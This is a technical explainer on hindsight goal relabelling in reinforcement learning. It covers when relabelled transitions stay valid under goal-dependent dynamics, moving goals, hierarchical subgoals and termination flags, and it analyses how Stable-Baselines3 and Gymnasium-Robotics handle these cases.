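An agent may train on several tasks with different reward functions. For example, a reaching task might count anything within 5 cm of the target as a success, while a pushing task might require the object to end within 2 cm. A push that ends 4 cm from the target is a failure, but the reaching task's reward function would score it as a success.

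This happened in UniROS, a toolkit for robot learning, as the comments in its *Source code for rl_training_validation.utils.multi_task_goal_env* explain. The program switches to a randomly chosen task at the start of each episode. An earlier version computed rewards using the code of whichever task was active during relabelling, even if the transition came from a different task. The same transition could therefore receive different rewards, and the program gave no warning.

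The repair was to save a task number in info with every step and use it to find the right reward function. This works only if the buffer keeps the number. With its default settings, Stable-Baselines3 passes an empty info, and the UniROS code falls back on the active task, which is the original error. The developers' comments warn about this fallback. Stable-Baselines3 has a similar weakness when it runs several environments in parallel, because it calls the reward function of the first one on the assumption that the others are identical.

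The agent also needs to know which task it is doing. If the reaching and pushing tasks can have the same state and target position, the goal has to include the task number. Otherwise, one state and goal would have two correct rewards, as in the example with the key.

### Rewards for more than reaching a place

A goal can be any setting of a reward function, such as how much weight to put on speed and how much on saving energy, because the proof does not require a goal to be something the agent reaches. Relabelling then means computing the reward under a different setting. Choosing that setting is difficult because an episode has no achieved goal to use as the new label.

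Labelling each episode with the task that gives it the highest total reward works badly. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if one task always gives more reward than the others, every episode will get that task's label. Their method instead draws a set of candidate tasks at random, compares the new episode with past ones on each, and picks the task on which the new episode ranks highest. On simulated navigation and robot tasks, this led to better final performance than the alternatives they tested, in some cases with a fifth as much experience.

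Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, reached a similar answer from theory. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from an agent's behaviour, which reward it was pursuing. They show that under one standard formulation, the best way to relabel an episode τ is to draw the task z with a probability proportional to

p(z) exp[ R(τ,z) − log Z(z) ],

where p(z) is how common the task is and R(τ,z) is the episode's total reward on it. Z(z) is large for tasks that are easy or pay well, so subtracting its logarithm puts the tasks on a comparable scale.

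For example, with two episodes and two equally common tasks, estimating Z for each task by averaging exp(R) over the episodes gives a log Z of 9.62 for task A and 4.43 for task B.

| Episode | Reward on A | Reward on B | A after subtracting log Z | B after subtracting log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.38 | −1.43 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | −0.62 | 0.57 |

The raw rewards would assign both episodes to task A. After the correction, the first episode gets task A with 86% probability, and the second gets task B with 77% probability.

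HER's "final" strategy is a special case, in which the reward is minus infinity if the episode ends anywhere but the goal, and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, only the goal achieved in the last state can be selected. Eysenbach and colleagues include the time step in the state because the reward depends on whether the episode is at its last step.

Both methods recompute the reward for the task they pick, so the rewards are correct. But they pick the task based on how the episode turned out, which can cause a selection effect. A later section covers this effect.

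### Goals that many states satisfy

Everyday goals usually leave most of the state unspecified. For example, "the cube is on the left" can be true whatever the pose of the robot's arm. HER can handle such a goal, as it did with the position of a box, but the researchers have to choose before training which parts of the state count towards the goal.

Many recent benchmarks use the complete state as the goal, which avoids the choice. The relabelled rewards are then correct, but for a harder task than the intended one. In a cube-placing task, for example, the robot must put the cube in the right place and also reproduce the exact angles and velocities of its arm.

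Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the goal say which parts of the state matter. In their method, goal-set hindsight relabelling (GS-HER), a goal consists of a reference state g and a query q, a list with a 1 for each number in the state that has to match and a 0 for each that does not. The agent succeeds in state s' if the average squared difference over the marked numbers is small enough:

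Σᵢ qᵢ (s'ᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ qᵢ ≤ ε

Suppose a state consists of the cube's position and the arm's position, the agent arrives at (5, 8), and the reference state g is (5, 2). If the query q is (1, 0), only the cube matters and the agent succeeds, but if q is (0, 1) or (1, 1), it fails. All three records are valid because the reward is a fixed function of the next state and the full goal (g, q). The network must receive the query as an input, since the same reference state can lead to different rewards.

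During training, GS-HER draws queries at random and uses no information about what the numbers in the state mean. The researchers combined it with four existing learning methods and a simple one of their own, all trained on fixed datasets of robot behaviour. On tasks that involved moving objects, the average success rate rose from 24.5% with complete states as goals to 55.0% with GS-HER. Restricting goals in advance to the numbers that mattered for the official task gave a slightly higher rate of 60.6%.

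The benefit depends on how much irrelevant detail the state contains. In mazes where the agent is a point, the full state is already a sensible goal, and success barely changed (47.2% and 47.5%). In a maze with a four-legged robot, where GS-HER might have helped by ignoring the legs, success fell from 82% to 54% with one learning method and from 61% to 30% with another.

GS-HER also lets users change what counts as success without retraining. The researchers tested the same trained agent on seven kinds of goal, using one cube-moving task and one learning method.

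| What has to match | Complete states as goals | GS-HER |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position (the official task) | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and angle | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, angle and opening | 59% | 85% |
| Cube angle | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and angle | 52% | 29% |

The rewards for the last row were as correct as those for the others. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain too few useful examples of this combination, or that training on many queries at once may make the queries interfere with one another.

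## What if the goal changes how the world behaves?

Relabelling works because the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever goal the agent has. In the derivation, this let the dynamics come out of the sum over commanded goals. If the next state follows P(s'|s,a,g) instead, the dynamics have to stay inside the sum. Among the records with a given state s, action a and relabelled goal g', the next states then follow

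Σ_g λ(g) P(s'|s,a,g),

where λ(g) is the share of those records that the agent gathered while pursuing g. The learner needs P(s'|s,a,g'), but it gets a blend of the responses to all the goals the agent happened to pursue. Accurate rewards don't help, because r(s',g') only scores whichever next state the record contains. More data doesn't help either, since it only brings the estimate closer to the blend.

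### The attendant at the door

Suppose rooms A and B lie behind the same locked door. An attendant asks each visitor where they are going, and opens the door with probability 0.9 for visitors bound for A and 0.1 for visitors bound for B. Visitors can request entry as often as they like, and each request takes one step. A back staircase also leads to both rooms, which always works and takes five steps.

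A visitor bound for B would need ten requests on average, so the staircase is better. Now suppose the learner has seen only visitors bound for A and relabels all their visits with goal B, whether or not the door opened, so that the choice of goal adds no distortion of its own. It estimates that the door opens 90% of the time, so it sends visitors bound for B to the attendant.

Adding real experience of goal B only partly corrects the estimate. An equal mix of real and relabelled visits gives an estimate of 0.5. If four fifths of the visits are relabelled, as in HER's usual setting, the estimate is 0.74, and it stays there as long as the proportions don't change.

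| Records stored under goal B | Estimated chance of opening | Expected requests | Better route, on this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visits for B | 0.1 | 10 | Staircase |
| Visits for A, relabelled | 0.9 | 1.1 | Attendant |
| Half real, half relabelled | 0.5 | 2 | Attendant |
| One fifth real, four fifths relabelled | 0.74 | 1.4 | Attendant |

The attendant sometimes lets in visitors bound for B, so every relabelled record here shows something that could have happened to such a visitor, and the only error is in how often each outcome appears.

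With only relabelled visits, the error in the value of asking is (0.9 − 0.1) times the difference between the Q-learning target when the door opens and the target when it stays shut. If the staircase took a single step, a refusal would make little difference to a visitor, so the two targets would be close and the same wrong probabilities would cause only a small error.

### Weighting the outcomes

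The learner can correct the proportions by giving each record a weight, equal to the probability of its next state under the new goal divided by the probability under the old one:

w = P(s'|s,a,g') / P(s'|s,a,g)

For visits relabelled from A to B, an opening gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and a refusal gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. Among 100 visits for A, we expect 90 openings and 10 refusals. After weighting, they count as 10 openings and 90 refusals, which restores the correct probability of 0.1. (Weights that correct for the choice of goal or for the choice of actions do different jobs, which later sections cover.)

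But calculating the weights requires knowing how the attendant behaves towards both groups, including the 0.1 that the learner was trying to find out.

The outcomes also have to overlap. If the attendant always opened the door for visitors to A, their visits would contain no refusals, and reweighting could not add any. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020), which moves experience from one environment to another, requires that any transition possible in the new environment also be possible in the old one. The reverse is not required, because an outcome that occurs only in the old environment gets a weight of zero.

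Even with known probabilities and full overlap, large weights make the estimate unreliable. Ten visits for A have a 35% chance of containing no refusals, in which case the weighted records would consist entirely of openings, just like the unweighted ones.

### Keeping the part of the goal that matters to the environment

Avoiding the mismatch is often better than correcting it. Many goals have one part, h, that affects the dynamics and another that only determines the reward. The learner can treat h as part of the state and relabel only the rest of the goal. The dynamics P(s'|s,a,h) are then the same before and after relabelling, so the original proof applies again.

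Physical conditions that vary with the task fit this pattern. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of aggressive driving, which may work on a dry racetrack but fail on an icy road. If a task consists of a destination and a road surface, a drive on ice can be relabelled with a different destination, but not with a dry road. The same applies to a robot's weight, the friction of a table or a broken joint.

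In the attendant's building, h might be a department. If the attendant treats everyone visiting a given department alike, the learner can relabel freely among that department's rooms. The learner is then relabelling only among tasks with the same dynamics.

The drawback is that less experience can be shared. If the attendant treated every room differently, h would be the whole goal, and there would be nothing left to relabel. The programmer also has to know what belongs in h. If h omits something that affects the dynamics, the blend returns, and the program gives no error message.

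### Other people and other agents

The attendant is a simple case of another agent that reacts to the goal. Such reactions cause problems only when the other agent knows something about the goal that the state and action leave out, for instance because a car has displayed its destination. If a pedestrian steps back because a car is turning towards them, and the state includes the car's position and heading, the reaction is part of the ordinary dynamics.

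Teammates usually do know the goal. Suppose two robots are carrying a table to the kitchen, and the learner relabels one robot's experience with the garden as the goal. The other robot was still pulling towards the kitchen. If a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' actions and π₂ is the second robot's policy, the first robot sees the dynamics

Σ_{a₂} π₂(a₂|s,g) P(s'|s,a₁,a₂),

which depend on g through the partner.

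Recording both actions solves this. The table's movement depends on the two forces, not the robots' reasons for applying them, so P(s'|s,a₁,a₂) does not depend on the goal. If one program controls both robots, it can learn values for pairs of actions and relabel the shared goal as usual. If the partner is a person, the learner also has to predict what that person would do next under the new goal, because the value of the next state depends on that action. A partner who is still learning adds a separate problem, because old records no longer match the partner's behavior.

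The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes competitive experience replay as using self-play between two agents to generate a curriculum for exploration. This is different from correcting for a partner who reacts to the goal.

### Starting in a different place is harmless

As the proof showed, the starting state can depend on the goal without making relabelled transitions invalid, because it affects how often the agent reaches a state but not what happens after an action taken there. Andrychowicz and colleagues allow for this by drawing the starting state and the goal together.

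This holds only if the state records everything relevant about the start. For example, if visitors to A start with a key in their pocket that the state doesn't show, the start will affect what happens at the door.

### Traces of the old goal that the record leaves out

A hidden key is an example of partial observability, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The goal can then appear to change how the world behaves even though it doesn't.

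Replace the attendant with a badge reader that opens the door for anyone with a badge. The agent can pick up a badge at reception, but its camera doesn't show whether it has one. Suppose it has learned to collect a badge in 90% of its trips to A, but does so in only 10% of its trips to B. If x is the full state and o is what the agent observes, the observed dynamics are

P(o'|o,a,g) = Σ_x P(x|o,g) P(o'|x,a).

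The badge reader's behaviour, P(o'|x,a), does not depend on the goal. The goal does affect P(x|o,g), the chance that the agent has a badge given its goal and what it can see, because earlier actions depended on the goal. The door opens 90% of the time for A and 10% for B, as it did with the attendant.

Weights are a poor solution here. Unlike the attendant's 0.1, which was a fixed fact about the building, this 0.1 reflects the agent's current habits on its way to B and will rise if the agent starts collecting badges on those trips.

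The better fix is to add to the state either the badge or enough of the agent's past observations and actions to show whether it went to reception. Some agents use a neural network with a memory to summarise the past. If that network also receives the goal as input, its stored memory depends on the old goal, so the learner has to recompute the memory from the start of the episode with the new goal.

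The Craftax experiments by Matthews and colleagues could have this problem, since what lies just outside the agent's view may depend on where its earlier goal led it. Their agents still gained a lot from training on every goal, so hidden state does not necessarily cancel the benefit, though it is unknown how much it reduced their gains.

### When the camera can see the goal

In some tasks, the goal is an object that the agent has to find by sight. *Addressing Sample Complexity in Visual Tasks Using HER and Hallucinatory GANs* (Sahni, Buckley and colleagues, 2019) considers a wheeled robot that has to find a pebble on a road and drive up to it. The robot receives only camera images, with no separate input for the goal.

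Suppose the robot ends an episode at an empty patch of road. HER would relabel the episode as a success, as if the pebble had been there, and so reward the robot for reaching bare road. But the images show no pebble at that spot, and may show the real one somewhere else. If the pebble had been there, the robot would have seen different images, so both s and s' are wrong for the new goal.

Sahni and colleagues address this by editing the images. They trained an image generator, HALGAN, to add the goal object to an image at a chosen position relative to the robot. For each transition, the method calculates where the object would appear if it lay at the robot's chosen end point, then adds it to the images from before and after the transition. The two edits must be consistent, so that the object grows larger as the robot approaches and ends up where the robot stops. The method computes the reward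 by comparing the robot's position after the transition with its position at the end point.

The team compared HALGAN with a naive version of HER that rewarded the last state of a failed episode but left the images unchanged. On the pebble task, naive HER still learned faster than ordinary Q-learning with no relabelling, apparently because the extra rewards encouraged the robot to explore. With HALGAN, the robot began learning almost immediately. Two harder tasks, set in a simulated room, required the agent to drive to a red box or to pick up the red box and carry it to a green one. The agent learned both tasks with HALGAN but neither with naive HER. Another method, which rewarded images that resembled pictures of the goal, succeeded in some runs.

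HALGAN needs its own training images, taken near the goal and labelled with the robot's position relative to it. The experiments used between 2,000 and about 6,800 images, although with 1,000 the robot learned the pebble task only slightly more slowly. The robot also has to know its own position. The generator uses only relative position, so it can't account for a wall that should hide the object or for a change in lighting.

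Editing an image also can't change what physically happened. If a robot drives through an empty space and the generator adds a heavy box there, the record shows the robot passing through a solid object. The edit works best for goals that don't affect the robot's movement until the robot reaches them.

### Goals that move

HER assumes the goal stays fixed throughout the episode. If the agent must catch a moving object, the goal's position changes at every step, and relabelling with a place the agent reached replaces the moving goal with a stationary one.

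Suppose the goal in a long corridor moves one cell to the right at every step, and the agent can also move at most one cell per step. An agent two cells behind will never catch up. But if the learner relabels its experience with fixed cells as goals, the agent appears to cover the two cells and reach the goal. The next state in each relabelled record combines the agent's new position with the goal's old one, even though the goal should have moved too. An agent that learns from these records will head for the goal's current position without allowing for its movement.

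Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found in *DHER* that standard HER can be worse than no relabelling on tasks like this. Their method, Dynamic Hindsight Experience Replay, combines two failed episodes into a successful one. Suppose a robot's gripper reaches some point at step 8 of one failed episode, and the goal passes through the same point at step 12 of another. Pairing the gripper's steps 1 to 8 with the goal's steps 5 to 12 gives an episode in which the two meet.

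This can be valid even though nobody ever saw that episode. If M(g⁺|g) is the probability that the goal moves from g to g⁺, and neither the goal nor the agent affects how the other moves, the joint dynamics are

P(s'|s,a) · M(g⁺|g).

Any step by the agent can then go with any step by the goal. The goal's record has to contain whatever determines its next move, such as its direction. If the goal follows a timetable, the time has to be in the record too, because the example above moves the goal's steps four places earlier. (DHER also picks its pairs by looking at where the agent ended up, and a later section considers whether that matters.)

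The test tasks largely meet these conditions. Fang and colleagues moved the goal by a set rule, in a straight line or a circle, while a simulated arm tried to reach it or push a block to it. DHER learned these tasks, and the team transferred policies to physical robots. Grasping a real moving object is less straightforward, because the object's path changes once the gripper touches it. After that, the learner can no longer combine the two records freely.

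### A controller that follows subgoals

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy chooses a subgoal and a lower-level controller takes the individual actions to reach it. The subgoal is an action for the higher level and a goal for the controller, so the effect of relabelling it depends on whether the higher level's record or the controller's is changed.

Changing the subgoal in the controller's records is ordinary hindsight relabelling, since the robot's motors respond to the controller's actions and not to its subgoal. Changing the final goal in the higher level's records is also valid, as long as the controller receives only the subgoal. If the controller also receives the final goal, it plays the same role as the attendant.

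Changing the *subgoal* in the higher level's records is riskier, because the controller is part of the higher level's environment and responds directly to the subgoal. The controller also changes during training, so the same subgoal can lead to different outcomes in older and newer records in the buffer.

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, analyse an existing remedy called hindsight action relabelling. If the controller was given one place as its subgoal but reached another, the learner stores the place it reached as the subgoal, so the record matches what a perfect controller would have done. Gürtler et al. prove that the outcomes in these records follow a distribution that stays the same during training, provided that a subgoal specifies the full state.

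A subgoal usually specifies less, such as only the robot's position. Suppose a robot must reach a dock to board a platform that moves one metre per step. Early in training, the controller takes 20 steps to reach the dock, while the platform moves 20 metres. Later, the controller takes 8 steps, and the platform moves only 8 metres. Both records have the same starting state and relabelled subgoal, but different next states. A plan that relied on the slow controller will stop working as the controller improves.

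Gürtler and colleagues solve this by making time part of the subgoal, as in "be at the dock in 20 steps". The controller then runs for exactly 20 steps, however fast it is, so the platform always moves the same distance. If the robot ends up somewhere else, relabelling changes the place but not the time. They prove that this makes the distribution stable again if the rest of the world moves independently of the robot and the reward doesn't depend on how the controller got there. The second condition rules out penalising the higher level for the energy used on the way.

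Complete independence is unrealistic when the task is to board a platform or hit a ball. But contact is often brief, and the higher level can learn to choose subgoals that account for it. The method matched existing ones on four standard tasks. It also solved three new tasks with moving elements, on which an earlier method failed to find a stable solution.

The relabelled records show only successes, so the higher level still has to learn which subgoals are feasible. The usual remedy is to leave some attempts unrelabelled and penalise subgoals that the controller misses. The outcomes of those attempts change as the controller improves, so the original problem partly returns.

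### Estimating the correction from data

Sometimes the part of the goal that affects the dynamics is unknown or differs for every goal. The learner then has to estimate the mismatch in dynamics. Most work on this is about transfer from a source domain, such as a simulator, to a target domain, such as a physical robot, that differs only in its dynamics. For relabelling, visits to A would be the source and visits to B the target.

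Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio of probabilities without modelling the dynamics. They train one classifier to predict which domain a transition came from given s, a and s', and a second to predict it from s and a alone. The ratio is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's. If the learner has three times as many visits for A as for B, the odds that a visitor was bound for B are 1 to 3 before the outcome is known and 1 to 27 after an opening. Dividing 1/27 by 1/3 gives 1/9, the weight calculated earlier.

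This requires some real experience of B. For a single door, a learner with that much experience could estimate the 0.1 directly. The classifiers are more useful when the mismatch follows a pattern, for instance when the attendant's attitude is the same at a hundred doors and the learner has real visits for B at only a few.

Weighting by the ratio is often unstable, and it performed poorly in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments. Their method, DARC, instead adds the logarithm of the ratio to the reward. This penalizes the agent for transitions that are more likely in the source than in the target, so it learns not to rely on them. DARC did much better than weighting in their tests, which included a robot with a joint that worked only in the source domain.

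However, a penalty does not guarantee a correct estimate. In the attendant's building, with a cost of 1 per step, DARC would subtract 2.2 from the reward for each opening and add 2.2 to it for each refusal, ignoring a bonus it gives for varied behaviour. Each request would then cost 2.76 on average, and getting through the door would appear to cost about 3.1. That is closer to the true cost of 10 than the uncorrected 1.1, but it is still below the staircase's 5, so the agent would keep asking. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC finds a near-optimal policy, but the margin of error is wide when the mismatch is this large.

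Other methods filter the source data. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) selects transitions by their value and how well they fit the target's dynamics. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows source data from several dynamics, which is closer to a replay buffer filled under many goals. Filtering makes sense for removing outcomes that could never happen under the new goal, but it is less suited to the attendant example, where both outcomes can happen under both goals. There, keeping all the openings gives an estimate of 0.9, and dropping them all gives 0.

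Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that similarity between transitions is the wrong thing to measure. Two jumping robots may lift a leg in the same way, but the one with the heavier upper body then falls over. They therefore compare Q-learning targets. For each source transition, a model predicts the reward r̂ and next state ŝ' that the target domain would have produced, and the mismatch is

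| (r + γV(s')) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ')) |,

where V is a value function learned only from target data. The larger the mismatch, the less the transition counts. They prove that the true error in the training target is at most this mismatch plus (1 + γL)ε, where ε bounds the model's prediction errors and L limits how steeply V can change between nearby states. The method did consistently well across 16 combinations of datasets in six environments.

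The bound suits environments where each action has one predictable result. With the attendant, the model would have to predict a single next state for an event with two possible outcomes. The method would probably be right to give openings less weight than refusals, but its weights depend on how much the outcomes are worth rather than how likely they are, so it would recover the probability of 0.1 only by coincidence.

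### Why relabelling can help anyway

Some evidence suggests that relabelling can be useful even when the dynamics don't match. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. Its method, HFR, relabels an episode with a task that the episode would help the agent adapt to. Wan, Peng and Gangwani designed HFR for tasks that share the same dynamics, but in an appendix they also tested it on two sets of simulated robot tasks where both the reward and the dynamics differ. In one, a four-legged robot had to reach a location, and in the other, a two-legged robot had to run at a given speed. Relabelling still gave some benefit without any correction for the dynamics, which surprised them, and HFR did better than the alternatives.

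This shows that relabelling can be useful even when the samples it produces are not valid. Both sets of tasks had sparse rewards, so an agent without relabelling had little to learn from. Roughly correct information about how to earn a reward may be better than none. The main experiments, where all tasks shared the same dynamics, fit this explanation. Relabelling helped a great deal when rewards were sparse but usually made no difference when the reward gave detailed feedback.

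The mismatch may also have been mild. A running robot with somewhat different physical properties still moves forward when it pushes off, whereas the attendant's behaviour nearly reverses from one goal to the other. The learning method may have helped too, because it was built on PEARL, which infers the current task from a batch of recent transitions. Those transitions contain information about the dynamics as well as the reward, and an agent that can tell which dynamics it faces has part of the missing state. But relabelling also mixes transitions from different dynamics in the same task's buffer, which could make the dynamics harder to tell apart.

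The effect of an invalid record depends on the kind of mismatch. It may still encourage an agent to explore, as in the pebble task, but it can also teach the agent to go to the wrong place, as can happen when the goal moves.

Wan and colleagues did not test a version that relabelled only among tasks with the same dynamics. Their result shows that relabelling helped more than it hurt on the tasks they tested, but not how much it hurt or how much better training on a valid dataset would have worked.

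## What if reaching the goal ends the episode?

In the earlier corridor example, the agent could stay in its goal cell and keep collecting rewards. Many tasks instead end when the agent reaches the goal, such as a maze that ends at the exit. The physics of such a task doesn't depend on the goal, but whether the episode continues after a step does. Arriving in cell 3 ends the task if the goal is cell 3, but is an ordinary step if the goal is cell 4.

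A learner keeps track of this with a termination flag d, which it stores with each transition. The flag is 1 if the step ended the task and 0 if the task went on. In the Q-learning target, a flag of 1 removes all later reward:

r(s',g) + γ [1 − d(s',g)] max_b Q(s',b,g)

Ending the episode at the goal technically breaks the assumption that the dynamics don't depend on the goal, because the same action in the same state can lead to cell 3 under one goal and end the task under another. But the learner usually knows the rule for ending, whereas it didn't know how the attendant would treat a visitor. It can therefore recompute the termination flag from s' and the relabelled goal g', as it does the reward. The next states still follow P(s'|s,a), so the relabelled dataset is valid. Errors arise when a program recomputes the reward but copies the old flag.

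### Success, crashes and time limits

Some episodes end for reasons unrelated to the goal. *A tale of two goals* gives the example of a robot falling over, which means the task has failed whatever the robot was trying to reach. In such cases, the flag should be 1 under every goal.

A time limit, by contrast, usually doesn't end the task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the programming interface that Gymnasium-Robotics extends. It distinguishes *termination*, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from *truncation*, which happens because time has run out. In the paper's example, a car has to complete a number of laps. If the finish line terminates the task, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the task ends before the crash. If the program only truncates the episode there, the agent should drive as though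 the race will continue.

After a truncation, the learner still adds its estimate of the last state's value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small grid with two goals. A Q-learner that treated time limits as real endings did not learn the best policy for an agent with unlimited time.

The estimate has to be for the state in which time ran out. When a buffer stores episodes back to back, the entry after a truncation is the start of a new episode, so *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU routines for reinforcement learning, uses a separately supplied value there.

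For a task that ends on success, the flags work out as follows.

| What happened after the step | Flag under the commanded goal | Flag under the relabelled goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had reached the commanded goal, so the episode ended | 1 | 1 if s' satisfies the new goal, otherwise 0 |
| The robot had crashed, so the episode ended | 1 | 1 |
| Time ran out | 0 | 1 if s' satisfies the new goal, otherwise 0 |
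| The episode continued | 0 | 1 if s' satisfies the new goal, otherwise 0 |

The learner needs only two facts, whether the robot crashed and whether s' satisfies the new goal. A single stored flag doesn't provide both, since a 1 could mean either a crash or a success. The program has to record crashes separately or recognise them from the state.

The third row matters for HER's "final" strategy. When an episode fails because time runs out, its last transition has a flag of 0. The relabelled goal is where the agent ended up, so the flag has to change to 1.

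(If the task is to arrive within ten steps, the time limit is a real ending, and the state has to include the step count.)

### What a copied flag does to the values

Suppose every move in the corridor succeeds, the discount is 0.9, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step.

An agent with goal 2 moves from cell 1 to cell 2, and the episode ends with a flag of 1. The learner relabels this step with goal 4. From cell 2, the agent would need two more moves, the first earning 0 and the second earning 1, so cell 2 is worth 0.9. The correct target for the step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the learner copies the original flag, the target is 0, as if the agent could earn no reward after cell 2.

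This error can occur only if the new goal comes from outside the rest of the episode, because the episode stopped at cell 2. The goal might come from a list, another episode or an all-goals update. HER's "future" and "final" strategies avoid the error because the only goal they can give an episode's last step is the one that step achieved.

The opposite error can happen under either strategy. An agent with goal 4 moves from cell 1 to cell 2 and continues, so the flag is 0. The learner relabels the step with goal 2. The task would have ended there, and the correct target is 1. With a flag of 0, the target is 1 plus 0.9 times the value of being in cell 2 with goal 2. If the buffer also contains steps on which the agent stayed in cell 2, relabelling gives each of them a reward of 1. The estimated value of staying grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, and eventually approaches

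1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The task gives a reward of 1 only once. The size of the error in the estimate depends on the reward and on whether the agent can stay at the goal. If it can't stay, its best option in an endless task is often to step away and come straight back.

| Reward | Correct value of arriving | With a flag of 0, if the agent can stay | With a flag of 0, if it has to leave and return |
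|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −4.74 |

With HER's usual rewards of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, the error disappears if the agent can stay at the goal, because collecting 0 forever is worth the same as ending the episode. With rewards of 1 and 0 instead, the learner could also correct the error by capping every target at 1, the largest possible return.

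Inflated values don't always change what the agent does. If every route to the goal becomes ten times as valuable, the shortest is still the best. The choice can change when the agent can stay at the goal after some arrivals but not others. Suppose a ball can reach its target in three steps and overshoot, or brake and stop there after five. In a task that ends on arrival, these are worth 0.81 and 0.66, so overshooting is better. With a flag of 0, stopping appears to be worth 6.56, while overshooting appears to be worth 0.81 plus the value of any later return to the target. The agent may then learn to brake, which delays its arrival by two steps.

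### How current software sets the flag

The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium-Robotics has a function for each kind of episode ending, `compute_terminated` and `compute_truncated`. Both take the same inputs as `compute_reward` and follow the same rules, so `info` can record a crash. The sample code for relabelling substitutes a new goal and calls all three functions again.

*A tale of two goals* does the same. Its learning procedure draws a transition, relabels it four times out of five, and then recomputes the reward and the flag.

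Matthews and colleagues use a goal-specific *pseudo-termination* function, which gives the termination flag for any state and goal. When the agent achieves its commanded goal, the program inserts a flag and draws a new goal, but the game continues from the same state, which is why the termination is "pseudo". An all-goals update needs a separate flag for each goal, because picking up a first piece of wood completes "hold one piece of wood" but not "make a stone pickaxe".

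#### Stable-Baselines3

Stable-Baselines3 recomputes the reward for relabelled transitions but reuses the stored done flag, changing it to 0 if the episode ran out of time. This is correct if reaching the goal never ends the task, because the flag is then 1 only for crashes, which end the task whatever the goal is.

If success does end the task, the result depends on how the library picks goals. Under its "episode" strategy, the last step of a successful episode can receive a goal from earlier in the episode but keep a flag of 1 that no longer applies. Under "future", the default, a step can receive the state it has just reached as its goal, in which case it needs a flag of 1. In a 15-step episode that runs out of time, at least 22% of relabelled transitions on average need this flag, but all of them get 0.

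The example in Stable-Baselines3's *HER* documentation has this problem. It trains DQN on 15-bit rows, and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.envs.bit_flipping_env* ends the episode when the agent matches the target. The rewards are 0 and −1, and the agent can't stay at the target because every action flips a bit. The commanded target is always a row of ones. Arrivals there have the correct done flag because they ended the episode, but relabelled arrivals at any other row have the wrong one.

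The missing flags don't change the best move, so the mistake is easy to miss. With a discount of 0.9 and one wrong bit left, flipping that bit is worth 0 and flipping any other is worth −1.9. Without the flags, the values would approach −4.74 and −5.74. The gap shrinks from 1.9 to 1, so a network with imprecise estimates is more likely to confuse the two moves.

Writing a correct compute_terminated function doesn't help, because the library calls only the environment's compute_reward function when it relabels. A user has to change the buffer's code or let episodes continue after success. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* lists no change to this behaviour in the releases of April and June 2026.

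The library's predecessor, Stable Baselines, took a different shortcut. Its *Source code for stable_baselines.her.replay_buffer* gives every relabelled transition a flag of 0, though a comment raises the possibility of comparing the achieved and desired goals instead. This rules out unwanted flags of 1, but it also leaves every relabelled success without its flag. It can also erase the flags on crashes, except under "future", where the program doesn't relabel the last step of an episode. When a relabelled fall has a flag of 0, the learner adds the value of lying on the floor, a state from which it may have no experience.

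TUHH's *Rethink q-computation of SAC in respect to Goal Replay*, an undated entry in a software project's issue tracker, describes the same problem in SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. It explains that the stored flags refer to the commanded goal, and that the learner should add no future value if a step reaches the relabelled goal.

### When arrival should not end the task

In some tasks, the agent has to stay at the goal. *A tale of two goals* includes one in which a cart must move to a given position and stay there, balancing a pole throughout. A state is terminal only if the pole has tipped too far. With a reward of 1 per step at the goal and a discount of 0.9, the value of arriving and staying is 10. Setting the terminal flag to 1 on arrival would be a mistake here, because stopping at the target and racing through it would both appear to be worth 1.

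The researchers also gave agents a sequence of intermediate goals, or waypoints, to follow. One agent received only the next waypoint and learned to reach it as if nothing came after. In a maze where it steered a car at constant speed, it often reached a waypoint facing the wrong way, too late to make the next turn, and its success rate levelled off at 20%. In the cart task, where reaching a goal did not end the episode, the same kind of agent reached its final goal but slowed down before every waypoint so that it could stop there.

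Another agent received the next two goals. Reaching the first earned a reward of 1 and made the second the current goal. Only reaching the second could end the task. This agent reached all the test goals in the car maze and passed through the cart's waypoints without slowing down.

Relabelling such an agent's experience changes both goals, so the learner must recompute whether the step reached the first goal and which goal is current afterwards. The current goal is part of the next state, so copying it from the original sample would be as wrong as copying the flag.

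### What stopping early leaves out

If an episode ends at the commanded goal, the agent records nothing beyond it. If the agent always starts in cell 0 and its commanded goal is always cell 1 or 2, it will never see cells 3 and 4, however often the learner relabels its experience.

The recorded transitions are still valid, because the episode stops only after the step has happened. Ending the episode at the goal changes only μ in the earlier proof.

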